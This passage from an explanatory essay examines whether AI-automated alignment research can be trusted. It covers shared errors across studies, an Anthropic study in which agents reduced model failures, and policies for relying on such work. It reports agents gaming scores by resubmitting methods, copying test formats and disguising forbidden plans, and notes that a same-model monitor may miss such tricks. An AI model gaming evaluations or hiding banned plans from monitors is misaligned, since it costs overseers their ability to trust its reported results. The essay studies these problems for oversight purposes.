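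Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to three sources. Agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and a whole field may use the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to see, but others don't show up even when someone compares the studies two at a time. For example, when two coins are tossed, "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the coins match" are each true half the time, and knowing that one is true doesn't change the probability of either of the others. But all three are true together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent of one another.

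A single change can also make many studies unreliable at once. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

Safety engineers can address part of this problem with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which others, with a probability for each. If the shared assumption had its own place in the diagram, the calculation would give 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100,000. But somebody has to notice the assumption and estimate how likely it is to fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which deals with weaknesses in safety arguments, warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate between AI systems does not solve the problem either, because it divides a claim into steps of a deductive argument and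 has no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that share errors.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

The August 2026 announcement accompanied a study of how well AI agents can do one kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

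For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and sharing their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents were not allowed to train the model on test questions or have it copy a stronger model. They also had to write a short paper about each method before seeing its score, so they could not make up a justification afterwards.

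Three to five tests measured each failure, and a perfect score on each was 1. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed, much as Burns and colleagues had done for their students. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Because a single share of 0 makes the product 0, a method had to improve the model's score on every test to score above 0.

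For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, these methods reduced bad behaviour in audits where another AI system made up new situations and talked to the model. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

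Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

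The announcement said the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases. In five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it used only 200 instruction-following prompts and rejected a method only if the uncertainty ranges before and after training did not overlap, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more modest title and says that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities.

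Another experiment comes closer to the plan of having each generation of models help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some alignment training but not most of it. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had been optimising for the same audit, and a model that does well on ten known failures can still have others.

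A monitoring system found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the true rate could be higher, because a suspected case counted only if Opus 4.8 confirmed it, and Opus 4.8 may miss tricks that another copy of itself would judge harmless. The researchers note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

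These results support the first half of Carlsmith's argument, that AI can already do useful alignment research when experiments can measure success. They do not test the second half, because nobody used the agents to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. They also do not refute Bowkis and colleagues, who warn about work that people cannot judge reliably. The agents never had to decide whether a model was safe to release. People had chosen what to measure, and the failure of training on a single test suggests that the results depended heavily on that choice.

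The agents also tended to choose similar approaches. In their work on sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This similarity does no harm when a test decides which method works, but it would matter a great deal if a company counted the agents' studies as independent evidence that a model was safe.

### How far to rely on the results

The most cautious policy is to accept only work that people can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving AI systems, even untrusted ones, safety problems with easily checked numerical results, such as how well a model resists jailbreaks. People would then have more time to decide which numbers matter and whether a technique will still work on smarter models. This policy gives up AI's help where human judgement is weakest, and a company that followed it strictly could not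 accept an AI-written overall safety assessment. It also misses failures that nobody has thought of, because there are no tests for them. Even numerical results need protection from gaming, since the agents in Anthropic's earlier experiment found ways to raise their score that the researchers had not foreseen.

Auditing a sample of the work lets people use more of it. To find out how much an audit is worth, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Suppose the second team finds 12 of 40 planted errors and also three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contain about

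3 / (12/40) = 10

real errors, seven of which are still undiscovered. The number will be higher if the agents' own errors are harder to recognise than the planted ones, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

Audits take a lot of expert time, and auditors can judge every paper sound but miss a doubtful assumption that all the papers share. A company's own auditors are likely to share some of its assumptions, and they have less reason than outsiders to question them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

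Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have fewer studies to check and fewer connections to trace. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. The better its predictions, the more the new studies have preserved. However, accurate predictions would show only that the new studies agree with the old ones, so any errors in the original conclusions would remain.

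A company can also require evidence that rests on different assumptions. This follows from the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, though they do not propose it as a rule. In the table above, one study of a different kind reduces the risk tenfold, while 95 more of the same kind make almost no difference. Agents do not reliably produce this variety themselves, so someone has to pay for it. In the April experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents without assigned research directions soon settled on a few approaches, while agents with different assignments kept exploring more widely and got better results. In the August study, different starting ideas from human researchers did not raise the scores. A company that looked only at scores might therefore decide not to pay for variety, even though it would make the evidence more independent.

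How much people rely on AI research can also depend on the stakes. A company might let AI decide which experiment to run next, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but demand much stronger evidence before a release. Similarly, Carlsmith would use models that may be scheming only where they have no way to cause a catastrophe. Under the rule for acting from the previous section, a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous mistake is acceptable only if the possible loss is less than 19 times the gain. The five studies with a shared assumption could therefore justify a small trial but not the release of a system that might do irreversible damage. The drawback of this policy is that AI research counts for least in the decisions where people most need help. A company can lower the stakes by restricting what a new model may do, but this also makes the model less useful.

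Finally, a company can delay deployment until the evidence improves. Carlsmith considers slowing AI development extremely important even if safety research can be automated, because rushing that research while AI is improving very fast would be dangerous. But he doubts that the world could sustain a long pause. By October 2026, thezvi saw a growing consensus for slowing the most advanced AI, though stronger competition from Google and Meta might complicate it (*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). A company that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and waiting also delays the new system's benefits. Waiting helps most when people know what evidence is missing and need time to collect it, for example by running a study that avoids a doubtful assumption shared by the existing studies. It helps much less if nobody has noticed that they share the assumption.
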